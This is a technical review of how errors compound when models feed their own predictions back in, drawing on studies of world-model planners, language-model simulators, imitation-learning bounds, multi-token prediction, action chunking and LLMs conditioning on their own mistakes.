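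The conditions were also favourable, because the image of the finished task came from an expert run with the same starting positions. When it came from a run with different starting positions, the longer rollout raised success only from 25% to 32%, and results got worse on five of the 16 tasks. The 76% depends on intermediate targets from an expert who had already solved the task, which a robot facing a new task would not have. On recordings from a real robot arm, the learned predictors ranked actions reliably for targets at most five recorded frames away, but nobody used the predictors to control that robot.

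These results are consistent with the success of short rollouts in 2019. Janner and colleagues used a learned estimate of future reward to judge the state at the end of each rollout, so the rollout did not have to reach the goal. Alrasheed and colleagues judged the final state only by its distance from the target. Li and colleagues took an approach between these two, favouring plans that pass through a predicted state from which the goal is reachable in the remaining steps, according to a learned estimate.

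Limiting the search to actions proposed by a policy also reduces exploitation, because the policy proposes mostly sensible actions and the world model has fewer strange ones to overrate. In a further experiment, π0, a robot policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions, proposed eight action sequences at each step, and the world model chose among them using the expert's intermediate targets. This raised success from 65% to 77% without lowering it on any task. On the seven tasks where π0 had the most room to improve, more than 16 proposals brought no further gain. On four tasks with new objects or movements, however, π0 alone succeeded 2.5% of the time, and the world model raised this only to about 6%.

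### Language models as simulators

Language-model agents make similar predictions, often without a separate world model. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a command to open a door and assumes it worked. If the agent does not check, it plans its route through the next room, and the wrong belief can affect later decisions even after it fails to get through. Song and Cai had a small trained model also predict each result, and made the agent reconsider when the two predictions disagreed. This raised the success rate to 84%, compared with 67% for an agent that simply replanned, but this large comparison used a simulated agent calibrated on GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

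Other systems explicitly use a language model as a simulator. Given the history and an action by the agent, the model predicts the web page or tool result that would follow. The program puts this text where the real response would go, so the agent chooses its next action as if the prediction were an observation.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained two small language models to predict an environment's next response in five text environments. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the exact response 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, a household game, 79% of the time in WebShop, a mock online shop, and 49% of the time for the results of software tools. To test longer runs, they had seven agents complete tasks with a trained model simulating the environment, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often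 as the agents did when they worked directly in the real environment. In WebShop, they succeeded 67% as often.

The WebShop figure is higher than the one-step accuracy suggests. If every inexact prediction ruined a run, only 31% of five-step runs would survive. Many errors evidently concern details that don't affect the next action. The harmful errors were mainly in predicted search results, which a simulator can hardly guess. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the figure for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

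The WebShop agents also showed little sign of exploitation. On average, they succeeded in 22% of runs inside the simulator and 20% when those runs were replayed, compared with 30% when they worked in the real shop. Each agent followed one course of action rather than searching for the one with the best predicted result.

The simulator also helped agents check an irreversible step. Before an agent bought an item, the simulator predicted whether the purchase would complete the task, and if not, the agent kept shopping. All seven agents improved, but more checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo went from 18% to 33% with up to two checks per task, but only to 26% with up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and therefore its behaviour. Another reason may be that more checks give the simulator more chances to approve a bad purchase. If it wrongly approves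 one bad purchase in ten, an agent that submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved.

### When other people act too

Simulation is much harder when the outcome depends on what others decide. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the exact next board 65% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 21% when given one player's.

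In another test, the model ran for five steps and was scored on how well its predicted pieces matched the real ones. Given every player's orders, it scored 94% at the fifth step when it worked from its own predicted boards and 98% when it received the true board each time. Given one player's orders, it scored 55% and 87%. Working from its own predictions therefore lowered the score by 4 points in the first case and 31 in the second. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, which had no special training on the game and ran with low reasoning effort, lost 13 and 33 points.

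Ni and colleagues then had a game-playing program choose one player's orders over ten rounds inside each simulator, and replayed those orders in the real game. They counted a run as a success if the player finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories that count towards winning) as it had at the start. When the program played in the real game and saw each new board, it succeeded 65% of the time.

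| Simulator | Orders it received | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | everyone's | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | one player's | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6-Sol | everyone's | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-6-Sol | one player's | 84% | 40% |

The program did not use the simulator to compare plans, so selection cannot explain why the predictions were so optimistic when the simulator had only one player's orders. The simulators were biased, probably because they predicted opponents who were too passive. Unlike replaying a fixed list of orders, replanning on the true board each round would correct part of the error.

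The effect of selection appeared in a separate test, where a smaller Qwen model chose the best of several sets of orders. When the model received only its own player's orders, the predicted gain kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 32, but the real gain did not. This matches the delivery example when the routes are equally good. When the model also received the opponents' orders, choosing among ten candidates worked nearly as well as choosing with the real rules.

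The same work includes a rare comparison of iterated and direct forecasts by language models. The models predicted whether the price of a bet on Polymarket, an online prediction market, would rise, fall or stay the same over 24 hours. Given all traders' orders, Qwen3-8B was right 63.8% of the time with a direct forecast and 61.2% when it predicted hour by hour from its own prices, even though the hourly forecast also received updates on real trading activity. GPT-6-Sol did slightly better by iterating, at 57.4% against 55.6%. The models probably differed because Qwen's training included 24-hour forecasts, whereas GPT-6-Sol was only asked a different question for its direct forecast and was not trained for that horizon. The differences are small, and none of the models had a lower average price error than a forecast of no change.

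### Using real results to correct a simulator

An accurate simulator doesn't help if the agent uses it badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents seldom called an available simulator. When they did, they often misread the result or kept planning without making progress.

Several remedies ground the simulation in something outside it. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found language models unreliable at simulating computer use over long horizons, and supplied the simulator with tutorials retrieved from outside sources. *PatchWorld* (2026) replaces the language model with a program that keeps an explicit record of the state, so small wording errors are less likely to build up from one prediction to the next. In a comparison over rollouts of up to five steps, it scored best among the simulators tested.

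Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used real results to correct a simulator during training. Their agents write code for data-science problems, and running every solution to score it is slow, so a language model predicts most of the scores. In their analysis, bias in the predicted scores leaves a gap between the trained agent and the best possible one that further training cannot close.

They therefore run about 10% of the groups of solutions for real, fit a curve from predicted to actual scores, and use it to adjust the other predictions. Training became three to four times faster and produced agents at least as good as those trained only on real runs. Because the curve uses only the predicted score, it can't lower the score of an overrated solution without also lowering the score of a good one with the same prediction. Refitting the curve at every step limits this problem, because if the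 agent starts producing more overrated solutions, more of them will also appear among the solutions run for real.

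## Error growth in models trained to predict the next step

A language model learns to predict each next token in recorded text, but when it runs, it predicts from text it partly wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that once the generated text departs from recorded text, later predictions depend on contexts that training may not have covered.

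*DistillLens* (2026) measures exposure bias in a small "student" model that learns to imitate a larger "teacher". It adds up how far the student's predictions diverge from the teacher's, both on text the student generates and on text from the teacher. If the total over 100 tokens is 13 on the student's text and 10 on the teacher's, the 30% excess is due to the student's own earlier output.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

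Imitation learning has the same problem. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, a policy learns from recordings to choose the action an expert chose in each state. A cloned driving policy that drifts towards the kerb reaches positions the expert never visited, and the recordings don't show how to get back.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the damage. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step of the expert's runs, and a step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert, so the chance of a mistake by step t is at most t · ε. In the worst case, every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1. Over T steps this gives

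extra cost ≤ ε + 2ε + … + Tε = ε · T(T + 1)/2

If ε is only the average error rate per step and the mistakes come early, the limit on the extra cost over T steps is T²ε. With ε = 0.001, that limit is 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200, so doubling the number of steps quadruples it.

Errors do grow this badly in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, whose formula matches a simple copying task. Each item in the sequence is one of two symbols and should be the same as the item before it. After a model that miscopies 1% of the time makes a mistake, it keeps copying the wrong symbol until another mistake restores the right one.

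| Length | Slips | Expected wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 |

These errors carry from one step to the next, as in the running-total task. The error grows roughly quadratically at first and then more slowly, because a model that no longer has the correct state is still right half the time.

Ross and colleagues also worked out what recovery changes. Start with a run in which the expert makes every decision, and hand the steps over to the policy one at a time. Each handover matters only if the policy disagrees with the expert there. If a disagreement raises the cost of the rest of the run by at most u, assuming the expert takes over again afterwards, the total is

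extra cost ≤ u · T · ε

When the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the total error grows only in proportion to T. In the copying task, u is about as large as T, because even a perfect copier would repeat the wrong symbol.

In this second formula, ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and behaviour cloning doesn't control that rate. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, runs the policy, collects the action the expert would have taken in each state the policy reached, adds these actions to the data and retrains. Data as Demonstrator does something similar for world models, using recorded states in place of the expert's actions.

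Language models have a close equivalent called on-policy distillation. The student writes a text, and the teacher provides target probabilities for each next token in it. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives that if a student learns only from the teacher's text, its error can grow with the square of the sequence length in the worst case.

### When the horizon penalty disappears

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic bound depends on the training loss and the class of models. For years, researchers had read the bound as a basic weakness of learning from recordings. The paper studied log loss, the standard loss for language models, which is the sum of −log(probability the model gave to the expert's action) over all steps.

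Suppose the expert is deterministic and is one of the |Π| policies the learner can choose from. With n recorded runs, a total reward per run between 0 and R, and a failure probability of δ, log loss gives

expert's reward − learner's reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon H doesn't appear. The older analysis, which counted wrong actions, had an extra factor of H.

The proof uses the probability ρ that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. The learner loses at most R in such a run, so its average loss is at most R · ρ. ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so minimising log loss means choosing the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable. This makes ρ shrink in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs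 are.

Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, but it starts from the average error per step, which doesn't show how errors are spread across runs. A policy that is wrong on 1% of steps might make one mistake in every 100-step run and so fail every time, or it might be wrong throughout 1% of runs and perfect in the rest.

The horizon can still matter in other ways. The table shows how the bound grows with H for a deterministic expert.

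| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total reward per run | no growth | H |
| Reward at every step | H | H² |

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use the same parameters at every step. But text is random, so the expert that a language model imitates isn't deterministic, and the bound shrinks only as 1/√n. It still has no factor of H when the total reward is fixed, for example when only the correctness of the final answer counts. With a reward at every step, the number of recorded runs needed can grow with H².

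Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, so that perfect imitation was possible. The horizon made almost no difference for a simulated walker or for the Atari game BeamRider. In a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, imitation got worse as the sequences got longer. Longer sequences required a more complex expert network, which breaks the assumption that the class of policies does not become more complex as the horizon grows.

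They also proved that access to the expert during training, as in DAgger, can't improve the bound in general when the steps share parameters, though it can help a great deal in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to fix at the second step. A learner that can ask the expert about its own mistakes learns how to fix them and doesn't need to master the first action.

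### What a wrong class of models costs

All of this assumes that some model in the class matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped that assumption. They measure the difference between two distributions P and Q over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = sum over all sequences s of (√P(s) − √Q(s))²

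which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no sequence in common. Their approximation factor C is the number in

D²(learned model, truth) ≤ C · D²(best model in the class, truth) + an error that vanishes with more data

If C = 1, training eventually produces a model as good as the best in the class, but if C = 1,000, the learned model's squared distance from the truth may be 1,000 times that of the best model, even with unlimited data.

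An invented example shows how C can grow with length. Suppose one document in a thousand is unusual, and the class contains only two models. Model A reproduces ordinary documents perfectly but assigns every token of an unusual document a tenth of its true probability. Model B is slightly wrong about every token of every document, which adds 0.002 to its log loss per token.

| Tokens per document | Extra log loss, A | Extra log loss, B | D² from truth, A | D² from truth, B |
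|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.787 |

Training with log loss selects B at every length, because A's rare failures incur such a large loss. But B's squared distance from the truth is about 10, 100 and 800 times A's at the three lengths. This is because B's errors at each token add up over a document, while A gets 99.9% of documents right regardless of length.

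Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is roughly H · log W for log loss, where W is the largest factor by which the model can underestimate a probability (10 in the example). If a model can give zero probability to something that happens, C can be infinite. They can remove the dependence on W when the true probabilities are available, as when a small model learns from a large one, but the factor H remains.

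Other next-token losses don't avoid this factor. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any method that fixes the rule for step 1, then step 2 and so on, using only the true distribution up to that step and its own earlier choices. Such a method can't account for how an early choice will fit with later ones. They construct a problem in which every method of this kind has a C of order H, even when given the full true distribution up to each step.

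This theorem matters less in practice than the one about log loss. In the constructed problem, the best model's squared distance from the truth is 2^−H for H tokens, or about 10^−30 for 100 tokens, so even an error a hundred times larger is negligible. The problem also gives each step its own parameters, whereas a transformer uses the same parameters at every step.

A method that compares whole sequences can keep C constant. The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from statistics, compares every pair of candidate models by taking the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each complete sequence. It passes this ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1. In the example, an unusual document of 1,000 tokens adds about 2,300 to A's log loss but can count for at most 1 in this comparison, so the ρ-estimator selects A.

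The ρ-estimator is hard to compute because it has to find the model whose strongest rival beats it by the least. This is feasible for a short list of finished models but impractical when training a large network. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a shortcut is unlikely to remove the problem. They study simple models that compute next-token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. For these models, a fast algorithm with a C much smaller than every power of H would disprove the standard cryptographic assumption that it is hard to find a hidden pattern of bits when some of the data is wrong.

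That does not rule out something like the square root of H. For sequences of only two symbols, they give an algorithm that splits the sequence into blocks of K tokens and fits each block as a whole. This lowers C from about H to H/K, so for 1,000 tokens and blocks of ten, C would be on the order of 100. But the data and computing time needed for their guarantee grow exponentially or faster with the block length.

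Whether the factor H appears also depends on how distance is measured. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) uses KL divergence, the extra log loss over a whole sequence, and finds an approximation factor that doesn't grow with H. In the example, B is the better model by this measure. The paper also finds a separate penalty of order H when the learner must pick a model from the class using limited data, so sequence length still matters under KL divergence.

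Which measure is more useful depends on the task. Some method of scoring documents between 0 and 1 puts B's 1,000-token documents at least 0.39 below real ones, while no such method puts A's more than about 0.001 below. But B's lower score might reflect only slightly unusual word frequencies, which few users would care about.

### Where the parallel with economics breaks

As in economic forecasting, training a model to predict one step ahead causes harm mainly when the model is wrong. McElroy's finding about linear models also carries over. Any distribution over documents can be written exactly as a product of next-token probabilities, so feeding generated tokens back into the model is not harmful in itself. The harm comes from which model training selects when none of the available models is correct.

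An economist's one-step loss covers only next month's forecast, whereas next-token log loss, added up over a document, is a loss on the whole document. The methods for avoiding error growth also have different drawbacks. Direct forecasting is less precise. The ρ-estimator needs about as much data as ordinary training when the model class is right, but far more computation.

Findley's large-sample result in favour of direct forecasts applies to every stationary series, whereas the factor H is a worst case. The loss for a particular language model may be much smaller. Current models are also trained by reinforcement learning on text they generated themselves, so results about next-token training cover only part of how they learn.

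### Must long outputs fail?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the best-known argument that errors must grow with the length of the output. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. This is the p^t formula with p = 1 − e. LeCun was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

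*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the reliability of a long text depends on a small number of decisive tokens, in which case the first assumption fails. If the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text, the probability of success falls more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts, and if that number stops growing, the probability stops falling.

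The third assumption fails whenever a model corrects a mistake. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance at each step of getting back on track. The table compares these possibilities when e is 1%.

| Tokens | No repair | Only √n tokens matter, no repair | 10% chance of repair per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 73% | 91% |
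| 10,000 | practically 0% | 37% | 91% |

The last column gives the chance of being on track at the end, the relevant measure if the user needs only a correct final answer. This chance levels off at r/(e + r), where r is the chance of repair. The copying task fits the same model with r equal to e, so its error rate levels off at one half.

Language models now regularly reach correct answers after many thousands of tokens of reasoning. If the chance of error per token, e, were 0.1% and models never repaired their errors, a 10,000-token answer would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Their success could mean that they repair errors or that e is much smaller. Reasoning models often visibly correct themselves, and a participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that such corrections already refute the idea that the chance of error can only rise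 with length. Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to real success rates but reports no results.

If a task twice as long contains twice as many decisive tokens, Arbuzov and colleagues' argument still implies that the chance of success decays exponentially, but with the number of decisions rather than the number of tokens. An agent can correct a mistake only if it has the information that would reveal it, and some actions can't be undone.

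How far a mistake spreads also depends on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models how strongly each token depends on earlier ones and concludes that code, where dependence is mostly local, is more robust than poetry. This conclusion seems too simple for large programs, where one wrong assumption about a shared function can break distant files.

Another participant in the forum discussion defends a version of LeCun's conclusion that doesn't depend on his formula. If a model's next-token probabilities differ from those of human text by a fixed amount on average, generated text becomes exponentially less typical of human writing as it gets longer, and the model must eventually work in contexts unlike its training data. Model B in the earlier example drifts in this way. But as a reply points out, users need text to make sense, which doesn't require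 it to be statistically indistinguishable from human text. The participant also expects the drift to do less harm where the training data contain many mistakes followed by correct text, as they do for grammar. Scientific papers would be harder, because authors rarely publish their false starts.

LeCun's preferred alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts compressed descriptions of the world instead of tokens, but it doesn't remove the need to iterate. The planners that Alrasheed and colleagues built on V-JEPA 2.1 also fed predicted states back into the model.

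### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is the closest equivalent to direct forecasting in language models. The model gets K extra outputs, called heads, besides the usual output for the next token. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) defines head k as predicting the token k + 1 places ahead from the text so far, without access to the tokens in between.

The model rarely generates its final text by predicting several words ahead at once, because the heads that do this usually predict each position independently. Suppose the next two words are equally likely to be "New York" or "San Francisco". One head gives "New" and "San" half the probability each, and the next does the same for "York" and "Francisco". Each forecast is exactly right for its own position, but drawing a word from each produces "New Francisco" or "San York" half the time. An economist who needs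 only July's unemployment rate doesn't have this problem, because a single forecast doesn't have to fit with others the way words in a text do.

Developers therefore use the extra heads in two other ways, the first of which is as a training aid. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), the model learns to predict several tokens, to stop it from relying on shortcuts, but still generates them one at a time. When the real previous token is always available, a model can often predict the next one from local patterns without learning the structure of the problem. Predicting several tokens ahead makes such shortcuts less useful.

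DeepSeek-V3, a large model from 2024, looks ahead this way over a three-token window, according to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025). *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning improves more in larger models. But the prediction heads still learn from recorded text, so they don't remove exposure bias.

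*Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) attributes the short lookahead of earlier methods partly to compounding error. It adds a second, coarser prediction that covers longer stretches directly, which reduced the error at longer horizons in tests of up to eight steps.

The second use of the extra heads is to speed up generation. They draft several tokens, and the main model checks them together and keeps those before the first rejection. If each draft token has an 80% chance of passing, given that the earlier ones passed, a draft of four yields 2.4 accepted tokens on average and a draft of eight yields 3.3. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) therefore learns from past checks how long the next draft should be. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed length poorly suits text that is easy to predict in some places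 and hard in others. With the standard check, the final text still follows the main model's probabilities, so drafting does not make it more reliable.

### Committing to a chunk of actions

Most current robot policies that learn from demonstrations use a form of direct prediction called action chunking. The policy predicts the next k actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy uses a new observation. This works much better than choosing one action at a time, which is surprising because the robot doesn't respond to new observations while it carries out those actions.

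In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested delayed policies to separate the possible reasons for the improvement. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step from an observation made several steps earlier, so it directly forecasts the expert's current action. The table shows success rates for the best chunk length and the best delay on simulated tasks from two standard collections, Libero and Robomimic.

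| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic, Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic, Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero, acting on observations from a fixed number of steps earlier works about as well as chunking or better, so chunking's benefit there can't come from making fewer decisions or executing a consistent sequence. Part of the benefit comes from how people demonstrate tasks. When opening a drawer, they often pause for several steps after reaching the handle. The current image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but an image from before the pause shows when the arm was about to arrive. Across Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action best.

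The other part is reduced compounding error. Older observations come from a point where the robot has had less time to drift, so they look more like the training data. In the worst case that Lazzati and colleagues analyse, an error of ε per action can grow to about 2^H · ε over H steps if the policy acts on the latest state. With chunks or delays of k steps, it grows to at most about (k + 1)^(H/k) · ε. For 100 steps, the multiplier on ε falls from about 10^30 to 26 billion with k = 10 and to 2,601 with k = 50. When the robot's commands are target positions, as they are for many arms, the errors are far smaller, at about H² · ε for a policy that acts on the latest state and H² · ε/k with chunks or delays.

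These limits hold only if the physics is smooth and predictable and the policy predicts a whole chunk of actions as accurately as a single action. If an object slips halfway through a long chunk, the policy can't respond until the chunk ends.

On Robomimic, a policy with a fixed delay still did worse than a chunked one. Lazzati and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many earlier moments, and that using all of these predictions works like averaging several forecasts. When they picked a random delay at every step, the policy did almost as well as chunking, even on the Tool Hang task.

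*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives another reason why chunks might help. A cloned policy that reacts to every observation can form an unstable loop with the robot, in which each reaction enlarges the previous error. Committing to a chunk interrupts this loop. But Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to a robot's actions and found that the errors didn't reliably shrink, either during the rest of the chunk or when the policy chose again after the error.

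Replanning works in model predictive control because a planner with a world model can work out how to reach its goal from an unexpected state. A cloned policy has learned only what the expert did in states the expert visited, so a new observation helps it only if the demonstrations covered similar deviations. Goyal recommends training policies on such deviations. The 2025 analysis shows that this is possible without asking the expert for help during training. Adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions while recording the demonstrations also captures how the expert recovers.

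## When a language model's own mistakes cause further mistakes

A language-model agent reads its own earlier mistakes at every later step. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier steps and measured how the model did afterwards, to find out whether reading its mistakes leads the model to make more.

### Planting errors in the record

Their running-total task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure can only come from execution. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The error rate per turn rose as the runs went on. A constant rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce the same result.

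The error rate could have risen because the context was getting longer or because mistakes were accumulating in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was about equally long in every version, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the planted errors.

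Both explanations were partly right. Even after a flawless history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further the more errors were planted in the history, which is self-conditioning. Length affected larger models much less. With an error-free history, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose.

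Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. In both cases the model produces a likely continuation of the text so far, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why increasing a model's size doesn't reduce self-conditioning.

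The scoring counts only the update, so a model that noticed a planted error and went back to the true total would lose a point. This probably happened rarely, because without written reasoning even the largest of these models couldn't add more than about six numbers in one turn, let alone rebuild a total from 99 earlier turns.

A further test on Gemma 3 12B kept only the most recent turns in the context. The shorter this window was, the longer the model stayed accurate. Part of the gain may come from the shorter context, since the window removes text as well as errors. Deleting old turns is also safe only in a task like this one, where the model needs only the last total. An agent that has changed files or accounts needs a record of what it did, which is the problem described in the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026).

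Asking the models to recheck their previous total at every turn worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first, but the rechecking soon filled their context, and accuracy collapsed earlier than it did without rechecking. The Qwen3 models, which ran this test with thinking switched on, barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

### Models that reason before they answer

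The Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning with thinking switched on, meaning that they wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The second is that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model sees only its short answers and works on each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. When Sinha and colleagues also deleted the old reasoning from these models' histories, the models stopped reasoning altogether, so the test couldn't show which explanation is right.

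They also noticed that the thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. If the models ignored those answers, they must have added up all the numbers from the first turn onwards, which is the closest thing to a direct forecast in this task. A strong reasoning model can do that, as GPT-5 showed in a separate test by adding more than 2,000 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. But this explanation seems to conflict with the scoring, which would count a true total as a wrong update if it followed a planted false one. The models may have used the previous total without mentioning it, or the scoring may have been different for this test. The difference matters in practice because a model that starts from the beginning also removes carried errors, while one that continues from the last total only avoids adding new ones.

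Thinking does not protect models in every task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The wrong solutions were real attempts by open-weight models at problems that these models solved only some of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

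| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 27 | 23 |

Two of the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested are in this table, and both lost about 15 points after a single wrong solution. The difference is probably because a wrong solution contains an approach that the model can follow, while a wrong total is only a number. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They wrote each attempt as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. The models' new attempts were more similar to a wrong attempt when they had seen it than when they had not. This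 fits the idea that deleting old reasoning is part of what protects thinking models.

Telling the models that the solution was wrong and warning them not to copy it did not remove the effect on most tasks. In runs where a model rejected the wrong solution on its own, NVIDIA's Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than with no earlier solution, but OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

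Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it found an error in the earlier solution. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the training raised the model's accuracy after one wrong solution from 18% to 41%. The untrained model scored 52% with no earlier solution. On the 2025 problems, the training raised accuracy by only two percentage points. The trained model also made less use of correct earlier solutions.

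GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three points, which suggests that the effect has become small in strong models, at least in mathematics. However, the wrong solutions came from weaker models, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro might find their own mistakes harder to recognise. *Pigeonholing* (2026) used the model's own wrong answers to spatial reasoning problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on each problem with a clean context had a rank correlation of 0.52 with its accuracy after two wrong answers. A model can therefore go wrong on a problem that it usually solves, but a correlation doesn't show how much accuracy fell overall. None of these experiments covers the leading reasoning models of late 2026, and none plants errors in a long agent run by a frontier model.

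### A wrong count that stays wrong

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used a task that more cleanly separates new errors from those carried forward from earlier replies. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processes 400 records one at a time. Each record has a short code, two numbers and a random string. The model replies with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, the model instead reports a duplicate and gives the count. Its replies stay in the context, and nothing else there states the count.

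In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong, and a repeat on another machine gave the same result. Serval then changed one of the model's replies after step 100 so that the count was 10 too high. When he checked 16 to 20 steps later, the count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs with the same change, a program put a reminder of the true count before each new message. The model returned to the correct count in every run, usually at the next step and never later than the second.

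This is purely a carried error. The model added 1 correctly at every step after the change, so it made no new errors, but every count was off by 10 until outside information replaced the value, as in the linear model with b = 1.

The experiment provides little evidence about self-conditioning. The altered history had only one false jump among about a hundred correct steps, whereas Sinha and colleagues planted many errors. Adding 1 is also much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total. Serval himself points out that the model may just be continuing a simple pattern, and warns against applying the result to harder arithmetic.

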